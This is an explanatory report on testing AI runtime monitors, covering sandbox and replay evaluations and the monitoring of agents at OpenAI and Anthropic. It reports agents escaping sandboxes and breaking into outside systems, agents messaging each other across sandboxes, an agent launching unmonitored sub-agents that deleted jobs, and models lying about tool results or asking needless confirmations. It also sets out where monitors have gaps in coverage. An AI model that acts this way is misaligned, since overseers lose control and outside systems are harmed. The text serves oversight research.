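In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor directly. Their simulated agent plans casualty evacuations for a military medical unit. One of its rules is that an aircraft under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent could break this rule through a series of commands that each comply with it on their own, by requesting the marking, planning a route across the front line, adding a note about ammunition to the cargo list and then sending the aircraft across.

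The monitor combines three checks: where things are or could go, what happened earlier and when, and the content of the free text. It tries each command on a copy of the simulated world and lets the real command proceed only if the result breaks no rule. Of nine designed attacks, seven succeeded against each check alone, three against the best pair, and none against all three together. The monitor raised no false alarms on the nine harmless sequences.

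The researchers then used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner and ran 12 episodes per condition. When they inserted a hostile instruction into its input, the model reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. If about six of the monitored episodes would also have reached a forbidden state without the monitor, it caught all six, but its miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The monitor also blocked an average of 4.6 commands per episode when there was no hostile instruction, although the agent could try another plan after each refusal.

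A larger experiment used a scripted planner that was not programmed with the rules. It broke them in 308 of 400 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The 308 failures exceed the 299 needed to support a miss rate below 1%, but the result applies only to this planner in this one invented mission. With the monitor, deliveries of the patient's record fell from 100% to 85% because the planner could not reach a permitted facility in the remaining episodes.

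The most useful findings were faults in the monitor's own set-up. Randomly generated scenarios showed that the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type, which the hand-written tests had not shown. Further checks found three tools that could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself an authorisation that was supposed to come from its commanders. The researchers fixed these faults and ran the experiments again, but they can't rule out others.

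These tests favour the monitor in two ways. Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks against their own rules, and they acknowledge that such a set makes the system look better than it is. The monitor also read the exact state of the simulated world. In a real evacuation, it would depend on reports that may be late or wrong, so even a perfect set of rules could miss a violation. The check on free text is even weaker, because it looks for a fixed list of words, which an attacker could evade by rephrasing the note.

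### A sandbox that was not separate from the world

All these tests assume that an agent's actions in the sandbox have no effect outside it. This assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in internal tests of hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents could reach a shared internal service with previously unknown flaws.

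The agents also used that service to exchange messages. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents did this, each in a separate sandbox. Their runs were therefore not independent, and agents that copy each other's methods provide much less evidence about a monitor's miss rate than the same number working alone.

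The incident also shows that an agent can recognise a test and still act carelessly. Many of the agents reasoned explicitly about how the evaluation would grade them, and OpenAI describes the break-ins as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Some agents declined to take part after reading what the others were doing.

At Anthropic, Claude models mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had left it connected. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that in the three cases known by July, the models treated outside organisations' systems as part of the exercise. Breaking into a computer is correct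 in a hacking exercise but a serious failure outside it, and a monitor that reads only the agent's commands can't distinguish the two cases. The monitor also needs reliable information about which machine each command will reach.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. A separate security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. That alarm would count as a success in a test that covered only the monitors, not the staff's response. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now says staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

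OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is rare evidence from real misbehaviour. However, during the investigation, the company used what it learned to improve the monitor's detection of the same kinds of behaviour. The monitor may therefore perform worse on a new kind of incident than it did in this retrospective test.

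### Staged and real misbehaviour

Since agents seldom misbehave on their own in tests, developers often have to stage misbehaviour, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Staged misbehaviour may be easier to detect than real misbehaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found that scripted conversations in which a model deceives tended to look more test-like than honest ones, though they call for more research. A monitor trained on such examples could detect signs of a test instead of deception. It would then do well in the sandbox but fail in real use, much as some road-anomaly detectors appear to have learned to detect traces of pasting objects into images. Running the monitor on honest but test-like conversations would expose the problem, because it should not flag them.

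Staged misbehaviour can also be harder to detect than real misbehaviour. A tester may instruct an agent to hide its actions from the monitor, while an agent that misbehaves without being told to may describe what it is doing as it pursues its task, as many of OpenAI's agents did in their reasoning.

Evaluation awareness can push the measured miss rate in either direction too. In this invented example, an agent misbehaves 100 times in a sandbox and recognises the test in 60 of those cases:

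| How the agent behaves when it recognises the test | Misses, test recognised | Misses, test not recognised | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More openly | 3 of 60 (5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 13% |
| More secretively | 15 of 60 (25%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 17% |

If real misbehaviour resembles the cases where the agent doesn't recognise the test, the real miss rate is 25% for the first agent and 5% for the second, yet the measured rates would make the monitor look better on the first. Reporting recognised and unrecognised tests separately would correct this, but only if the tester can tell which are which.

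Researchers can measure a monitor's real false alarm rate on records of ordinary use, like those the UK institute collected, and some replay real conversations to make tests more realistic. Real failures are much harder to collect. Anthropic's first search overlooked one of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged records. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Even a monitor that caught all four could have a miss rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

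## Forecasting deployment behaviour from replayed conversations

A developer can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing users and tasks. In a replay test, the new model receives a conversation that a real user had with an older model, cut off after one of the user's messages, and writes the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used replays to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real conversations after release.

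### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Write fixed instructions for a grader, a second language model that labels each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it labels is the forecast.
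5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results concern ordinary chat. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

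Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. The difficult prompts covered 13 of these changes, of which the replays got 12 right (92%) and the prompts seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors were ties on extremist content, because no model gave an extremist reply to the prompts. Without those three cases, the replays' lead is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

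Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from large differences in frequency between kinds of misbehaviour. In GPT-5.4, the most common kind was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for forecasts from replays and 0.87 for forecasts that assume nothing changes.

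A statistical test for GPT-5.4 also showed no overall advantage over that assumption (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence). The replays gave closer forecasts for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. They are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer cannot know in advance whether it will.

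The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as labelled replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
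| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after the release, when they had improved the replay software. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results by then, so those results could not have influenced the revision. The first set had no significant advantage over estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but the revised set did (p = 0.006). Later corrections, including one to an error that had weakened the difficult-prompt estimates, raised the second p-value to 0.047. Because the researchers made these corrections after seeing the results, they do not treat the final p-value as confirmation.

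### Where the largest error came from

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low. It implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own real conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference came from the replay set-up. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of changes in what users ask. The two errors multiply:

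forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate) × (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations).

The two factors can cancel out. If the set-up halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is correct by luck. For GPT-5.4, the set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

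Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. Imperfect imitation of tools could also contribute. Both are forms of simulator bias rather than sampling error.

Forecasts also depend on which conversations are replayed. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

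### Whether models recognise a replay

Evaluation awareness was much lower in replays than in constructed tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs in every group of constructed tests. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was being tested in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. Both rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

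In that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that contain another model's replies, which could seem out of place. The GPT-5.4 forecast tested this harder case. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replayed replies, compared with 2.2 per 100,000 in real use.

Constructed tests have not predicted deployment behaviour this accurately, even with the improvements by Ahlqvist and colleagues. Prediction is easier with replays because everything before the new reply comes from a real conversation.

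### Replaying agents that use tools

This advantage shrinks when an agent starts using tools. If a new coding agent runs a command that the old one did not, no real result exists, and the developer cannot safely run the command on live systems to get one. Williams and colleagues let another language model invent the results, as in earlier sandboxes, but gave it four sources of information:

- the original conversation, including the results of the old agent's commands
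- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A model based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A different judge might still find differences, because another GPT-5.4 model produced the simulated tool results and the researchers tuned both models' instructions over eight rounds.

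When researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report how these compared with its behaviour after release. The original record helps least when the new agent takes a very different path, which may be when a monitor is most needed.

### Replays from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, which is not much better than chance.

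The graders for deception normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Without that reasoning, the WildChat forecasts for these kinds of misbehaviour had an average error of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What replay can measure about a monitor

A grader resembles a runtime monitor that works after the event and has no fallback. If a share p of replies contain misbehaviour, the grader's miss rate is m and its false alarm rate is f, the share of replies that it labels is

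p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The study tested forecasts of this total. A correct forecast does not establish m or f, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the count it was checked against. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 replies contain invented facts, both before and after release, and the grader catches half of them without any false alarms. It labels 50 per 100,000 each time, so the forecast is perfect even though the miss rate is 50%. A grader that cannot detect some form of deception before release will also miss it afterwards.

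Replay is much better suited to measuring false alarms. A developer can run a monitor on a million replayed replies and have people check every alarm. If it raises 600 alarms and 50 are genuine, the false alarm rate is about 0.055%. The developer can then adjust the threshold to suit how the new model writes before release. Replays can also supply the large number of nearly independent scores that conformal calibration requires for a very low false alarm rate. But the calculator example shows that the replay set-up can change what a model does, so the developer still needs to check the rate on real conversations.

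Measuring how often a monitor misses rare, serious acts still requires constructed cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million replays would have only about a 10% chance of containing one such failure, and collecting 299 would take about 3 billion replays. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours riskier conversations. That would not help if the failure arises only from abilities that older models lacked, because users' past requests may never require those abilities.

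Searching replays for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of replays showed that the method would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculate that the search should have found any new kind of misbehaviour occurring at a rate above about 0.003%, but they assume that it recognises every kind that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is a single case and was fairly common.

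### Monitors already in use

Developers have published some figures on monitors that run on real traffic. Anthropic researchers describe a check on Claude Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, a short instruction prompts the model to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm it is, and how urgently a person should review it. The check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

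Self-assessment's true miss rate may differ from the 22% that the 78% figure implies, because the stronger classifier can also be wrong. If the classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of them, depending on how many it found among those the classifier missed. Self-assessment evidently finds some of these, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not. The figures concern harmful requests from users, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor detects an agent that misbehaves on its own.

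Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers agents used inside the company. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much of the internal traffic its monitors read after the event:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning from common agent software | Reply only | All |
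| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to researchers. The share checked limits how many failures a monitor can catch, however good it is. If the monitor reads a share s of the traffic and misses a share m of the failures it reads, its overall miss rate for failures that appear in a single exchange is

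1 − s(1 − m).

With s at 25%, even a perfect monitor misses 75% of such failures, and at 0.2% it misses 99.8%. An agent that misbehaves repeatedly is easier to catch. If each of ten harmful tool calls has an independent 25% chance of being checked, the monitor checks at least one of them 94% of the time. With a 0.2% chance per call, it checks at least one only 2% of the time.

Monitoring did not cover every agent. The blog describes a case in which an employee's agent started other agents, unmonitored and with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

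A search after the event can also leave out relevant records. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth hacking incident it eventually found because the roughly 141,000 records searched did not include the relevant set. A monitor's miss rate on the records it reads would not have included this miss.

Human reviewers also make errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms about faulty training tasks as false. The same mistake in a replay test would make a monitor's false alarm rate look too high, and could lead a developer to raise the threshold and miss more failures. The company also says it had checked its evaluations mostly by reviewing a sample of records afterwards. It has since added a classifier that can block an agent's attempt to break out of a test before the command runs, and has extended its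 after-the-fact checks to most other internal use of agents.

### METR's review of the monitoring evidence

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has examined such evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

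Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

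Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they did not measure the monitors' error rates themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.
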